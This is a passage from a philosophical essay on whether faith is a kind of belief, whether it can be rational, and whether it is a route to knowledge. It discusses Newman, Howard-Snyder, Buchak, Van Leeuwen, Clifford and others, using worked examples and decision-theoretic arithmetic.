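The difference between being convinced and being certain is a harder case for Newman. After the second test, Ruth was convinced that the wells contained solvent and no longer said "probably", so by Newman's account she had assented to the claim itself. Yet she could still have become surer, and a third test might well have made her so. Neither her feelings nor her imagination explains this very well, because she needed more evidence to become surer.

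Newman seems wrong that assent never has degrees, but right that it doesn't simply follow the evidence. Sam recognised an excellent reason to believe that his lottery ticket had lost, but he didn't believe it. Philosophers who now treat belief and credence as separate states rely on cases much like Newman's, but they don't have to accept that belief is all or nothing.

Even if Newman were right about assent in general, his view would only partly support the vicar. The evidence that Great Britain is an island includes maps, ferries and the experience of millions of people. Newman agrees that people shouldn't assent without sufficient grounds, so the vicar still has to show that his grounds are sufficient.

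### The four accounts side by side

| | How firm faith is | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Aquinas | Completely firm, more so than knowledge | God's authority, which the believer has reason to accept but can't see to be true |
| Locke | As firm as the evidence of revelation allows | Testimony that the believer takes to be God's |
| Kant | Unshakeable, in the case of moral belief | Practical grounds that are enough for the person but not for everyone |
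| Newman | Unreserved, like every assent | Grounds short of proof, with the help of God's grace |

Aquinas, Locke and Kant all rely on measuring a belief's strength separately from its standing. Aquinas and Kant do so to say that faith can properly be very strong without the kind of standing that a proof gives, while Locke does so to require that the two match. Newman also separates assent from proof, but he does not use a scale of strength, because he thinks everyone who assents to a claim assents to it equally. Catholics traditionally hold that divine faith is stronger than any merely human belief. Newman takes this to mean that divine faith is of a higher kind, because it comes from grace, and not that it is a greater degree of the same thing.

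The four would also give the vicar different advice if he woke one night wondering whether the dead really rise. Aquinas would tell him to expect such thoughts, which can come to anyone who believes firmly without seeing. Newman would tell him that a passing misgiving doesn't by itself end his assent. Kant would remind him that he was still committed to doing right, though this could support only his belief in God and a future life, not every detail of the creed. Locke would ask what had prompted the thought. If the vicar had noticed a weakness in the evidence that God promised the dead would rise, Locke would say he ought to be less confident.

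## Whether faith is a kind of belief at all

Aquinas, Locke, Kant and Newman all thought that people of faith accept the claims of their religion as true. Miriam, who has played the organ in her church for thirty years, isn't sure that she does. She prays every night, sings the creed on Sundays and gives away a tenth of her pension. She says she has faith, but that she can't tell whether there is a God because the arguments on each side seem about equally good to her.

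Philosophers disagree about whether faith requires belief. Buchak (2017), in *Reason and Faith*, sorts accounts of faith by whether they require belief, a weaker belief-like attitude such as acceptance, or something else, such as hope or a commitment to act. Only the accounts that require belief place faith on the scale from entertaining a claim to knowing it. All three kinds concern faith *that* a claim is true, whereas faith *in* a person is closer to trust.

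| What faith mainly is | Its place on the scale |
|---|---|
| Belief with a favourable attitude | Wherever the belief belongs, from thinking so to being certain |
| Reliance without belief | None, since people can rely on a claim while suspending judgment about it |
| Trust in a person | None, since a person isn't a claim |
| Hope | None, since people can hope strongly for what they think unlikely |
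| A commitment to act | None, since two people can be equally confident when only one is committed |

### Belief with a favourable attitude

Believing a claim, however firmly, is not enough for faith. Dora knows there is solvent in the wells, but she would never say she had faith that there was, because she wishes there weren't. Howard-Snyder (2013), in *Propositional Faith*, quotes Robert Adams's example of someone who believes Bill Clinton will win an election but plans to vote for George Bush. A genuine Bush supporter could hardly have faith that Clinton would win. Howard-Snyder adds that people of faith care about the claim, so they would tend to be disappointed if it turned out to be false.

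On the simplest account, faith is belief plus a favourable attitude towards what is believed. A vicar's faith that the dead will rise consists of believing that they will and being glad of it. Some accounts leave out the gladness. Richard Swinburne describes one on which a person of faith is just someone convinced that there is a God. On that view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Faith* observes, only its religious content distinguishes faith from a scientist's firm belief in a theory.

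A person can have faith in something and also have good evidence for it, contrary to Russell's definition of faith as firm belief without evidence. Howard-Snyder imagines a girl whose father has cancer. The doctor tells her the outlook is so good that she can plan on her father walking her down the aisle one day. She can have faith that he will, even with this good evidence. Faith seems to require, though, that the evidence fall short of proof. Buchak (2012), in *Can it be Rational to have Faith?*, notes that we might tell a nervous friend we have faith that she passed her exam, but we would stop saying so once she showed us her A.

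### The argument from doubt

If faith requires belief, Miriam doesn't have it. Howard-Snyder thinks that she could, and his main argument is short:

1. A person can have faith that a claim is true while being in doubt about it.
2. Nobody can believe a claim while being in doubt about it.
3. So a person can have faith that a claim is true without believing it.

Howard-Snyder uses "in doubt" to mean neither believing nor disbelieving a claim because the grounds on each side seem roughly equal. This definition makes the second step hard to deny. He supports the first step with examples of everyday speech. A man might say he doesn't know whether to believe his partner will stay, but has faith that she will, and his friends wouldn't find this puzzling.

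Howard-Snyder also argues that people who believe something tend to be surprised when they learn that it is false. Miriam would be heartbroken to learn that there was no God, but she wouldn't be surprised.

He does think faith rules out *dis*belief. A husband who believes his marriage won't last tends to say so when asked, and may start looking for somewhere else to live. He can still wish it would last, but he no longer has faith that it will.

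### Relying on a claim without believing it

If people can have faith without belief, something else has to guide what they do. William Alston suggested acceptance. His example is a general who must position his troops before he has enough information to believe that any particular plan is best. He adopts the plan that seems most likely to succeed and gives his orders as if it were right. Unlike belief, people can choose acceptance, and the claim they accept needn't strike them as true when they think about it. Otherwise they treat it much as they would a belief, and tend to assert it if asked.

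Miriam doesn't assert that there is a God, so acceptance is still too strong for her. Howard-Snyder proposes a weaker attitude, which he calls assuming. He describes hiking from Mexico toward Canada with a man called Captain Morgan when a rattlesnake bit Morgan, 24 miles from a highway in either direction and with no phone signal. Morgan decided that going on was slightly better than going back, and staggered forward on the assumption that help lay ahead. Howard-Snyder says that Morgan had faith that it did, although he had no tendency to say so and wouldn't have been surprised to find nobody. (Morgan survived.)

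In a religious version of the case, a churchgoer thinks Christianity is more likely to be true than any one of its rivals, but less likely than all of them put together. He makes his confession and takes communion on the assumption that the Christian story is true.

On Howard-Snyder's full account, someone with faith that a claim is true thinks it would be good if it were, has some desire that makes her care about it, takes a positive stance toward it (believing, accepting or assuming it), and is resilient when new evidence counts against it. She can be resilient without ignoring the evidence. A campaigner with faith that her candidate will win may become much less confident after a bad poll and still be resilient, as long as she keeps knocking on doors. J. L. Schellenberg goes further and holds that faith excludes belief. On his account, a person of faith deliberately pictures the world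 as one in which the claim is true and lets that picture guide her.

These accounts make it easy, perhaps too easy, to have faith without being unreasonable. Buchak points out that philosophers still have to say what standards apply to accepting and assuming, such as whether people should accept the likelier of two claims. If a claim only needs some chance of being true, people could blamelessly have faith in almost anything.

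### How defenders of belief can reply

Many believers who say they doubt are not in doubt in Howard-Snyder's sense. He distinguishes being in doubt from *having doubts*, which means seeing what look like grounds against a claim and feeling some pull toward disbelieving it. People can have doubts about things they believe, as the vicar does when he wakes in the night and wonders whether the dead really rise. So the argument depends on people like Miriam, to whom the two sides look even, and not on the fact that religious people often doubt.

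Defenders of belief can also say that Miriam believes more than she admits. She has relied on God's existence every day for thirty years, which is roughly what Williamson means by outright belief. The general relied on his plan without believing in it, but he had to act before the enemy arrived. Nothing forces Miriam to pray, so her reliance looks more like belief than his does. Alston could answer that it still doesn't strike her as true that there is a God. The disagreement is therefore partly about belief rather than faith, since Miriam may count as believing if steady reliance is enough, but not if belief requires a sense that something is so.

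If belief is weak, the churchgoer is less of a problem for the rule that faith requires belief. The churchgoer thinks Christianity is true in the sense in which people think a horse with a 45% chance will win, and Morgan may have thought in the same sense that help lay ahead. The rule survives, but it becomes so easy to satisfy that it hardly matters.

Finally, defenders can say that some of these people have hope rather than faith. That seems right about Morgan, who was desperate and took the better of two poor chances. It is less convincing about the man whose partner may leave, since he might stay loyal and plan their future throughout a year of not knowing what to believe. His case shows that faith doesn't require firm conviction. It is harder to settle whether faith requires any belief at all, because that depends on how little can count as believing.

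### Trust and hope

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Faith* defines faith as a trusting commitment to someone or something. This trust usually has limits. For example, Howard-Snyder has faith in his hiking sticks to keep him steady, but not to keep off bears. He thinks faith in something involves entrusting one's welfare to it, but faith that a claim is true need not. He could, for instance, have faith that a friend would survive breast cancer without depending on her for anything.

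People may be able to trust someone without believing he is trustworthy. In an example the encyclopedia takes from Speak, a man called Thomas grew up deeply distrusting the police. He is stuck in a dangerous spot, and an officer is waiting to catch him if he jumps. Thomas has evidence that this officer is reliable, but he can't stop believing that the police are untrustworthy. He jumps anyway, and he seems to have put his faith in the officer.

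Thomas can at least see the officer, but Miriam is unsure whether anyone is there to catch her. It is hard to see how she could entrust herself to God without at least assuming that God exists. If she can't, faith in God involves some attitude toward a claim, and treating faith as trust leaves open whether that attitude has to be belief.

Louis Pojman thought religious faith could be a profound hope. On his account, people who hope for something think it possible, aren't certain of it, want it, and are disposed to do what they can to bring it about. A profound hope also involves a very intense desire and a willingness to take great risks. Miriam could easily meet these conditions.

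Hope seems to require too little to count as faith, though. Sam can hope that his lottery ticket won while being 99.9% confident that it lost, but nobody would say he had faith that it won. Pojman could reply that Sam's hope isn't profound, since he has risked only the price of a ticket. But if Sam had sold his house to buy tickets, most people would more readily call him reckless than say he had faith.

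### Committing before the evidence is in

Some philosophers think the willingness to take risks is central to faith. McKaughan, for example, holds that faith consists mainly in action, and argues that people with suitable values can reasonably have faith even when their evidence is poor. Buchak has developed a detailed account of this kind.

She begins with the common idea that faith goes beyond the evidence, and asks in what way. People of faith can't just be more confident than they think their evidence warrants, because hardly anyone could knowingly be in that state, and faith is common. They also don't act as if they were certain. Someone who acted as if God's existence were certain would bet a million dollars on it to win a penny. And people who act on faith typically feel that they are taking a risk, which they wouldn't if they were certain from the start.

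Buchak's answer is that people of faith are willing to stop looking for evidence and act. On her definition, a person has faith that a claim is true, expressed by a particular act, if and only if:

- she performs the act, or would if she had the chance;
- the act is a risk on the claim, which means that she would rather do it if the claim is true, and would rather do something else if the claim is false;
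- she prefers committing herself to the act now to looking at more evidence first and then deciding.

Suppose a man's wife hands him an envelope that will show whether she has been unfaithful. According to Buchak, he shows faith in her if he leaves it sealed and a lack of faith if he opens it to decide what to do. A person with faith may still look at evidence for other reasons. For example, a Christian can study the historical evidence for the resurrection to persuade other people, as long as his own churchgoing doesn't depend on what he finds.

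On this definition, faith has no place on the scale of degrees of belief, because people who are equally confident can differ in whether they show faith. Suppose two women are equally confident that a friend will keep a secret, and each tells him one. If one tells him straight away and the other asks around about him first, only the one who didn't ask has shown faith.

### When it makes sense to refuse evidence

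Ruth's brother Joe used to gamble. He wants her to put her savings into a bakery with him, and she is 0.95 confident that he has stopped. He gives her a sealed envelope containing all his bank statements. Suppose that joining him is worth +10 to her if he has stopped and −40 if he hasn't, while declining is worth 0. The value of committing now is the average of the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

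0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−40) = 9.5 − 2 = 7.5

If the statements would settle the matter, she could open them first and join him only if he had stopped:

0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 0 = 9.5

So opening the envelope is worth 2, and leaving it sealed makes sense only if she would lose more than that by waiting, as she might if someone else is about to buy the shop. If she would lose 3 by waiting, whatever she found, opening the envelope first would be worth only 6.5. But if she can read the statements immediately and for free, she should. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence never lowers the expected value of a decision, and that it raises the value if some possible result would change what the person does.

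Some evidence couldn't change what Ruth does. Joining Joe has a higher expected value than declining as long as her credence is above 0.8, because at 0.8 the two are equal (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 0). Evidence that can't lower her credence below 0.8 therefore has no value to her, and she should refuse it if getting it has any drawback.

Joe might also be hurt if she opened the envelope. Buchak is unsure whether to count this as a further disadvantage of lacking faith. She suspects that people who complain that someone has no faith in them usually mean that he thinks worse of them than his evidence warrants, or doesn't value the relationship enough.

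Good's result assumes that people should go by the weighted average. Buchak thinks a rational person may give extra weight to the worst that could happen. One way to do this is to start from the worst outcome and add each possible improvement, multiplied by the square of the probability of doing at least that well. For Ruth, committing now would then be worth −40 + 50 × 0.95², which is about 5.1. Opening the envelope first would be worth 10 × 0.95², or about 9.0, so a cautious Ruth has even more reason to open it.

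Weak evidence has the opposite effect. Suppose the envelope is lost, and Ruth can only ask Joe's ex-wife. The ex-wife would warn Ruth off half the time if Joe were still gambling, and 15% of the time, out of spite, if he had stopped. A warning would lower Ruth's credence that Joe has stopped to 0.85. If Ruth went by the average payoff, she would ignore the warning and join him anyway. But a cautious Ruth needs a credence of about 0.89 to join him, so a warning would make her pull out. Before she asks, the cautious Ruth has an 80.75% chance of ending up with +10, a 16.75% chance of 0 and a 2.5% chance of −40.

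| | Going by the average | Being cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Commit now | 7.5 | 5.1 |
| Open the bank statements first | 9.5 | 9.0 |
| Ask the ex-wife first | 7.5 | 4.5 |

A cautious Ruth would rather not ask, even though asking is free, because the answer might mislead her into giving up something good. Buchak's most surprising result is that faith can be rational even when evidence is free, provided the person is already confident and any evidence she might find against the claim would be weak. Critics may instead take this result as an objection to this kind of caution, because it seems odd that Ruth would let the warning stop her once she heard it if she can see beforehand that it shouldn't.

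Someone as unsure as Miriam could still have faith by Buchak's definition. But with a credence of 0.5, her faith would be rational only if she had more to gain by being right than to lose by being wrong. Buchak thinks some religious believers meet the conditions for rational faith and others don't. In any case, committing herself would not give Miriam any more reason to think there is a God.

### "Think" and "believe" in five countries

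Philosophers have mostly asked what faith requires, but some psychologists and anthropologists have asked whether people ordinarily treat religious belief as a different state of mind from believing that it will rain. In *To Believe Is Not to Think*, Van Leeuwen, Weisman and Luhrmann (2021) examined whether people choose "think" or "believe", or the closest local words. Their three studies had 1,060 participants in total, in the United States, Ghana, Thailand, China and Vanuatu.

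In one study, 344 people completed 25 sentences by choosing between "thinks" and "believes". Ten sentences were religious, such as "John thinks/believes that Jesus Christ died for human sins". The others were about matters of fact, such as Brazil being in South America or somebody's father cooking noodles. In another study, 388 people filled the gap in the same sentences with any words they liked.

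The remaining study, with 328 people, kept the claim the same and changed the story around it. In one version, Kerry has taken courses at a medical school which teaches that water cures headaches and aspirin doesn't. In the other, Terry belongs to a church which teaches that prayer cures illness and medicine doesn't. Both women refuse aspirin, and participants chose whether to say that each "thinks" or "believes" that aspirin is not a cure.

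The figures below show how much more often people used "believe" in the religious cases. They are standardised differences, not percentages, and 0 would mean no difference.

| | Choosing a verb | Using their own words | Same claim, different story |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Ghana | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Thailand | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| China | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
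| Vanuatu | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| All five | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.10 |

Every difference was statistically significant except the one for the stories in Ghana. *"Think" and "believe" across cultures* (2020), an earlier report of the same studies, adds that Ghanaians choosing their own words preferred "know" for both kinds of sentence. The researchers suggest that people there may more often regard the supernatural as a matter of fact. But the Ghanaians were also the only participants who heard the questions read aloud, and they were rural adults, while the others took part on college campuses.

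People used "believe" no more often for obscure facts than for well-known ones, so they weren't using it merely to suggest that someone was unsure. The mostly Christian participants in Ghana and Vanuatu used it more often for the claims of their own religion, so they weren't using it to distance themselves from the claim either.

So people in very different places mark some difference between the two kinds of case, but this doesn't show that they are marking two states of mind. We are more likely to write "deceased" in a solicitor's letter and "dead" in a text message, though both words describe the same condition. Participants may have chosen "believes" for Terry because her opinion came from her church or mattered more to her, even if she holds it in the same way that Kerry holds hers.

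### Whether religious belief is a different attitude

Van Leeuwen had argued for two states of mind on other grounds, beginning with *Religious Credence is not Factual Belief* (2014). He calls the religious attitude "religious credence", which is unrelated to credences as numbers. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of his later book, *Religion as Make-Believe*, explains the contrast using the example of believing there is beer in the fridge. People who look in the fridge and see beer can't help believing it is there, and they stop believing it if they look again and the beer has gone. They act on the belief whenever it is relevant, and they take it for granted when they imagine other things, such as a thirsty guest opening the door. According to Van Leeuwen, none of this is true of religious credence. People in some sense choose it, evidence doesn't dislodge it, and it guides them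 mainly in religious settings.

Van Leeuwen compares this attitude to being absorbed in a game of make-believe. The comparison doesn't mean that religious claims are false. *The depth and limits of imaginative immersion in religious cognition* explains that his thesis is about the attitude people typically have when they make such claims, and that he accepts that some people believe them in the ordinary way. If Van Leeuwen is right about the vicar, the vicar's attitude has no place on the scale of degrees of belief, even if the vicar calls himself certain.

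Van Leeuwen's evidence includes studies of how people behave. Christians bid more in charity auctions on Sundays than on other days. Hindus play money games more generously near a temple, and Muslims give more to charity just after the call to prayer. Christians are much more likely to pray for a cancer to go into remission than for a severed leg to grow back.

The philosopher Neil Levy thinks ordinary belief can explain all this. In *Believing in Shmeliefs* (2024), he argues that religious beliefs behave unusually because of what they are about. They are often complicated and vague, so people need effort or a reminder, such as a temple, to act on them. Many people believe in evolution but can't say what follows from it about viruses, and even scientists fall back on cruder ideas when distracted. Catholics may leave the implications of the Trinity to theologians, much as patients leave their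 X-rays to a doctor. Szocik, in *A Failed Reactivation of Enlightenment Criticism of Religion by Van Leeuwen*, also attributes the difference to content.

Levy suggests a fair test, which is to suspect a professed belief if its consequences are plain to the person who professes it but it neither affects what he does nor responds to evidence. Anyone who really believed the "Pizzagate" conspiracy theory, that prominent Democrats were holding children captive, had an obvious reason to try to free them, but most people who repeated the story did nothing. Levy accepts that some people mistake this sort of play for belief. He doesn't deny that some religious people might do the same, but he denies that the studies show they do.

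Levy is more convincing about the auctions and the temples, since people also drive more carefully just after passing an accident, though they believed all along that driving was dangerous. Grief at funerals doesn't support Van Leeuwen much either, because a widow who weeps may still believe she will see her husband again, just as people weep at airports. The severed leg is harder for Levy to explain, because the claim that God can do anything is neither complicated nor vague. But believers might also think that God seldom works miracles so openly, which would give them a reason not to ask for one.

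Van Leeuwen (2026), in *The wide angle*, extends the theory beyond religion, writing that "anything can be sacralized." He thinks political disputes about factual questions, such as whether humans are changing the climate, become polarised partly because people come to treat claims they should settle by evidence as markers of identity.

Walter's certainty about the wells only partly fits the description of a religious credence. It resists evidence as a religious credence is supposed to, since he holds it out of loyalty to his brother and no test result would change his mind. But it also guides his actions everywhere, as a factual belief is supposed to, since he gave up the water at home as well as in company. If the features that Van Leeuwen groups together can occur separately, an attitude's resistance to evidence doesn't show that it isn't a belief, and it may just be a belief with poor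 standing.

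## The argument that faith is not a route to knowledge

Agnes, the vicar's churchwarden, says she knows that the dead will rise, though the vicar himself never claims to know it. When the publican asks her how she knows, she answers, "By faith." She is treating faith as a route to knowledge, a way of finding something out, like looking, remembering or asking somebody who was there.

Many philosophers deny that faith is a route to knowledge. They could be right even if Agnes knows that the dead will rise, because she might know it in some other way. Their three main arguments start from different facts about faith: it seems to go beyond the evidence, it leads people to incompatible religions, and anyone who takes God's word for something has to distinguish it from a human being's.

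### Confidence that outruns the evidence

Suppose faith is whatever fills the gap between Agnes's evidence and her confidence. The argument then runs:

1. Agnes's evidence that the dead will rise is either good enough for knowledge or not good enough.
2. If it is good enough, she knows because of the evidence, and faith adds nothing.
3. If it isn't good enough, faith makes her more confident but does nothing to support her belief or connect it with the truth.
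4. Confidence alone can't turn a belief into knowledge.
5. So faith never gives Agnes knowledge.

The fourth step holds, since Walter is fully confident in his belief about the wells and still doesn't have knowledge. If the argument works, Agnes's faith, like Walter's grudge, strengthens her belief without giving it a better claim to be knowledge.

The English mathematician W. K. Clifford gives the most famous example of such confidence in *The Ethics of Belief* (1877). A shipowner is about to send an old ship full of emigrants to sea. He suspects that it needs an expensive overhaul, but he tells himself that it has always come home safely and that Providence will surely protect the families on board. Eventually he sincerely believes that the ship is sound. It sinks in mid-ocean, and he collects the insurance. Clifford says he would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely.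 His belief would then have been true only by luck, because his trust in Providence did nothing to make the ship safer.

Clifford concluded that it is "wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone" to believe something on insufficient evidence. The Spectator complained in January 1877 that he was hardly justified in using the shipowner to show that credulity is wicked. The example does seem loaded, since the shipowner had passengers to protect and money to save, while Agnes's belief puts nobody in danger. Clifford argued that even harmless beliefs make people credulous if they are held on insufficient evidence, and that a credulous society would sink back into savagery. Agnes's belief seems very unlikely to have that effect. But she can be blameless and still lack knowledge, like Gettier's Smith when he drew his conclusion about the coins.

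Clifford's rule is a strict form of evidentialism, the view that belief should match the evidence and nothing else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemology of Religion* reports Alvin Plantinga's objection that evidentialism fails its own test, because there is no evidence for it. Evidentialists can answer that it fits our judgments about a wide range of ordinary cases, which is at least some evidence. Even partial confidence in such a theory would limit how confident someone could be that there is a God. If Agnes were 80% confident of a theory on which nobody should be more than 60% confident that there is a God, she could be at most 68% confident that there is one (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 1). The argument about the gap, though, needs only a weaker claim than Clifford's rule, that being confident isn't in itself a reason to think one is right.

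The third step is more open to question. A forecaster's hunch about next summer isn't evidence, but according to the encyclopedia, a good record of past hunches is. Faith could gain some credibility in the same way, but there is no such record because nobody has yet been able to check most of the claims that matter to Agnes.

Agnes might also have better evidence than she can put into words. Newman thought that many separate considerations could add up to certainty without anyone setting them out as a proof. In the encyclopedia's illustration, five independent arguments for God's existence, each with a probability of 75%, would together give about 99.9% (1 − 0.25⁵). Perhaps she has collected dozens of small reasons over a lifetime and forgotten most of them. But then her evidence closes the gap, and what she calls faith is her response to that evidence.

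An example in Ichikawa's *Faith and Epistemology* shows a different flaw in the second step. An officer on a starship under attack has to put thirteen groups of six people into an escape pod. One pod holds 80 and another holds 100. She works out that there are 78 people, so the smaller pod is big enough, but she is only fairly good at arithmetic and has no time to check. If she sends them to the smaller pod anyway, Ichikawa says, she is putting faith in her own arithmetic. Her evidence settles the matter, but without that faith she might not have believed her answer, and on most accounts knowledge requires belief.

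Faith can add something even when the evidence is good, by helping a nervous person accept what the evidence shows. This narrows the argument but doesn't refute it, because faith still can't make up for missing evidence.

### Defining faith as pretence

The American philosopher Peter Boghossian reaches the same conclusion with a much shorter argument. His book *A Manual for Creating Atheists* (2013) defines faith in two ways, as "pretending to know things one doesn't know" and as belief without evidence. He recommends replacing the word "faith" with the first definition wherever it appears. Agnes would then be saying that she pretends to know that the dead will rise.

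Repetti (2014), in a generally friendly review, objects that this is a persuasive definition, one that builds the disputed conclusion into the meaning of a word. Someone might similarly define a fetus as an unborn person and conclude that abortion is murder. If faith is pretending to know what one doesn't know, then it isn't a route to knowledge, but we would still have to find out whether Agnes has faith in that sense.

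Agnes is almost certainly not pretending, because people who pretend are aware that they are pretending, and she means what she says. In *Creating Atheists and Understanding Faith*, the Christian writer Phil Vischer reports that a friend who heard the definition said it described fraud. The definition fits the vicar even less well, because he doesn't claim to know. Repetti makes the same point with a believer who admits to not knowing whether there is life after death and takes the risk of living as if there is.

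Boghossian gives a reason for his view in a passage that the Christian organisation Stand to Reason quotes. He says that someone with sufficient evidence for a claim wouldn't believe it on the basis of faith. This is close to the second step of the argument about the gap, and the example of the starship officer is a problem for it too.

His definition does have some basis. Vischer, who rejects it, admits that Christians who can't answer a hard question sometimes say they take the matter "on faith", as if that were an answer. "Claiming to know what one doesn't know" would fairly describe them, and also Walter, who isn't religious.

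### Rival faiths

Agnes's cousin married into a Hindu family, whose faith is as firm as her own and leads them to very different conclusions. Clifford imagined a similar contest between two prophets. As he tells it, Muhammad taught that there is one God and that people will live for ever in joy or misery, while the Buddha taught that there is no God and that the good will eventually cease to exist. Both may have been honest, but they can't both have been right. Boghossian uses the conflict between scriptures in the same way, and Repetti, who teaches philosophy, has found it one of his more powerful arguments. Set out in full, it looks like this:

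1. People who rely on faith all use the same method, which is to believe firmly what their own tradition teaches.
2. The method leads them to claims that can't all be true.
3. So the method often produces false beliefs.
4. A method that often produces false beliefs doesn't give people knowledge, even when it happens to lead them to the truth.
5. So faith doesn't give people knowledge.

If 400 people believe on faith, divided equally among four religions whose central claims exclude one another, at most 100 of them have a true belief, because at most one of the religions is right. Faith then succeeds at most a quarter of the time, and never if all four religions are wrong.

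The figure of a quarter assumes that the groups are equal in size. If one religion had 280 followers and the other three had 40 each, faith could be right up to 70% of the time, but only if the largest group were correct. The figure also applies only to claims on which the religions conflict. If three of the four equal groups believed in a single creator, faith might be right about that three times in four. Neither rate would be high enough for knowledge.

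The argument is weakest at its first step. Suppose four villages have church clocks that all show different times, and only the one at St Mary's is right. The method "reading a church clock" works one time in four, while "reading the clock at St Mary's" works every time. Someone who has always relied on St Mary's can know the time, even though the other clocks mislead people. Agnes can likewise say that her method is to believe what the Church teaches. The reliability of that method doesn't depend on what happens when other people believe what *their* traditions teach. This is the generality problem that the stopped clock raised.

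We can't show that a method is reliable by describing it so narrowly that it had to succeed. A man who picks the winner of the Derby with a pin hasn't discovered the reliable method of sticking a pin in that particular name. But it is fair to count a method separately when it really differs from the others, as the clock at St Mary's does because it is the only one in working order. If God guided one religion and not the rest, its followers would have a good reason to count their method separately, even if their state of mind was the same as everybody else's. So we can't decide whether Agnes's method is reliable without deciding whether her religion is true, which is the question the argument was meant to avoid.

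Repetti adds that most people get their religion by accident of birth. If Agnes had grown up in her cousin's new family, she would probably have been just as sure that the Hindu scriptures were right. But plenty of knowledge depends on the same sort of luck. A girl who learns about evolution from a good teacher might easily have gone to a school that taught her to reject it, but she still knows that humans evolved.

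Disagreement is a bigger problem for Agnes once she is aware of it. A traveller who has just seen four church clocks showing four different times can't trust the next one she looks at, even if it is the one at St Mary's. She has a defeater, and she needs some reason to think that this clock is the accurate one. Agnes likewise needs a reason to trust her tradition over her cousin's. Feeling certain isn't enough, because her cousin feels certain too.

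She also has to apply the same standards to both. In The Secular Web's *Psychic Epistemology*, a former student of the Christian philosopher William Lane Craig accuses him of special pleading for judging other religions from the outside and his own from the inside. Whether or not the accusation is fair to Craig, the mistake is very common.

The reply about methods therefore shows that the argument doesn't prove that faith can't give anyone knowledge. Somebody who had never heard of another religion could ignore the argument. But it remains a serious challenge to people like Agnes, who have heard of several religions and can't say what sets theirs apart.

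### Recognising a revelation

Agnes's natural answer is that her religion is different because God revealed it. Aquinas and Locke would both have approved, since they thought of faith as taking God's word for something. If God exists and never lies, his word would be excellent evidence. But the answer leads to another argument:

1. To learn something from a revelation, a person needs a reason to think that it really comes from God.
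2. That reason must come either from the revelation itself or from something outside it.
3. If it comes from the revelation itself, the reasoning is circular.
4. If it comes from outside, the person is relying on ordinary evidence, such as the reports of witnesses.
5. So faith can't give knowledge without help from ordinary evidence.

In the letter that introduces his *Meditations* (1641), René Descartes wrote that we must believe God exists because the Bible says so, and must believe the Bible because it comes from God. He accepted both statements, but he saw that nobody could use them to persuade unbelievers, who would call the argument circular. He therefore tried to prove by reason alone that God exists.

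Locke argued that people who claim that God speaks to them privately reason in a circle. In his chapter on enthusiasm, his word for this kind of religious confidence, he says that they think an idea is a revelation because they believe it so firmly, and believe it so firmly because they think it is a revelation. He pointed out that the prophets of the Bible wanted more than their own conviction. Moses saw a bush burn without burning up, and he still got a second sign when his staff turned into a snake. Gideon asked for a sign even though an angel had already spoken to him.

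A miracle would be evidence from outside the message, but most people have only a report that somebody else saw one. David Hume argued in 1748 that we should reject such a report unless it would be even more miraculous for the report to be false. For example, suppose we start with odds of a million to one against the water in a village well having turned into wine. A witness who would falsely report such a thing only one time in a thousand says that it happened. This multiplies the odds in favor by a thousand, but they are still a thousand to one against.

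In the 1830s the computing pioneer Charles Babbage used the same arithmetic to reply to Hume. Each independent witness multiplies the odds. With two equally reliable witnesses the odds become even, and with three they become a thousand to one in favour. But the witnesses have to be independent, as Ruth's two tests did, and people aren't independent if they repeat one another's stories or belong to a group that badly wants a miracle.

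Even a real miracle wouldn't show who was behind it. If there are powers that can turn water into wine, some of them might be dishonest. Clifford imagined receiving visits from a heavenly being whose information proved correct whenever he tested it. He thought this would be a good reason to trust the visitor about things people can check, but not about anything else. Similarly, he would believe a chemist who told him how to make a substance, but not one who told him that an atom of oxygen had stayed the same for all time.

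Clifford allowed only that the visitor's record of being right would be a basis for interesting conjecture. That seems too strict. If the visitor had been right about ten thousand things no human being could have told him, it would be odd to give no extra credence to the next thing it said. Clifford's argument about the prophets themselves is stronger. A man's fine character is good evidence that he believed what he said, but it doesn't show that he was in a position to know it. Nor does the comfort people find in a doctrine show that it is true.

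### Whether trust has to be earned first

The first step of the argument assumes that people need a reason to trust a source before they can learn from it. Many philosophers reject this assumption for ordinary testimony, or being told things. Children learn their birthdays from their parents long before they can check whether their parents are reliable. The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid thought that people are naturally inclined to believe what others tell them, and that this trust is as basic as trust in the senses. On this view, a hearer can know something simply because someone who knows it told her, as long as she has no reason to doubt him.

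Hume thought that we trust people because experience has shown that they usually tell the truth. Clifford also wanted reasonable grounds for thinking that a witness was honest and could have known what he was talking about. Their view does not easily explain how small children learn so much from their parents before they have such grounds. Reid thought that we are naturally inclined to believe what people tell us, which is a problem when a stranger has something to sell, unless his view allows experience to teach us when to stop trusting.

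If Reid was right, perhaps God's word needs no checking either. But trusting a speaker is different from knowing who the speaker is. Suppose Ruth gets a letter on council notepaper saying that the wells are safe. She may be entitled to take the council's word without checking that it is honest, but that doesn't tell her whether the council wrote the letter.

People seldom check their post for forgeries, and she can probably learn from the letter without checking if it is genuine and nothing about it looks wrong. But if four letters arrived on the same notepaper and contradicted one another, she would need a reason to believe one over the others, such as confirmation from Helen by phone, before she could learn from any of them. Religious people who know about rival revelations seem to be in that position, so even if testimony is a basic source of knowledge, that doesn't help them much.

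The argument from dependence doesn't rule out one important kind of faith. Someone with good enough evidence that God had spoken could take his word about things nobody could find out unaided, and could know them if God told the truth. Locke would have accepted this. Faith would then be a route to knowledge in the way that believing Dora's report is, starting from ordinary evidence. Agnes can't replace that evidence with more faith, unless, as Plantinga thinks, God can give people knowledge of himself without such evidence.

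### Evidence that comes after commitment

Clifford's essay drew sharp criticism from the poet Matthew Arnold, among others, and led the American philosopher William James to write *The Will to Believe* twenty years later, according to Bivona's *On W. K. Clifford and 'The Ethics of Belief,' 11 April 1876*.

James thought Clifford was so afraid of believing falsehoods that he had forgotten the risk of missing truths. Evidence can't settle some choices, and people can't put them off, because waiting amounts to saying no. James thought people may follow their hopes in such cases if both options seem like real possibilities and a great deal depends on the choice.

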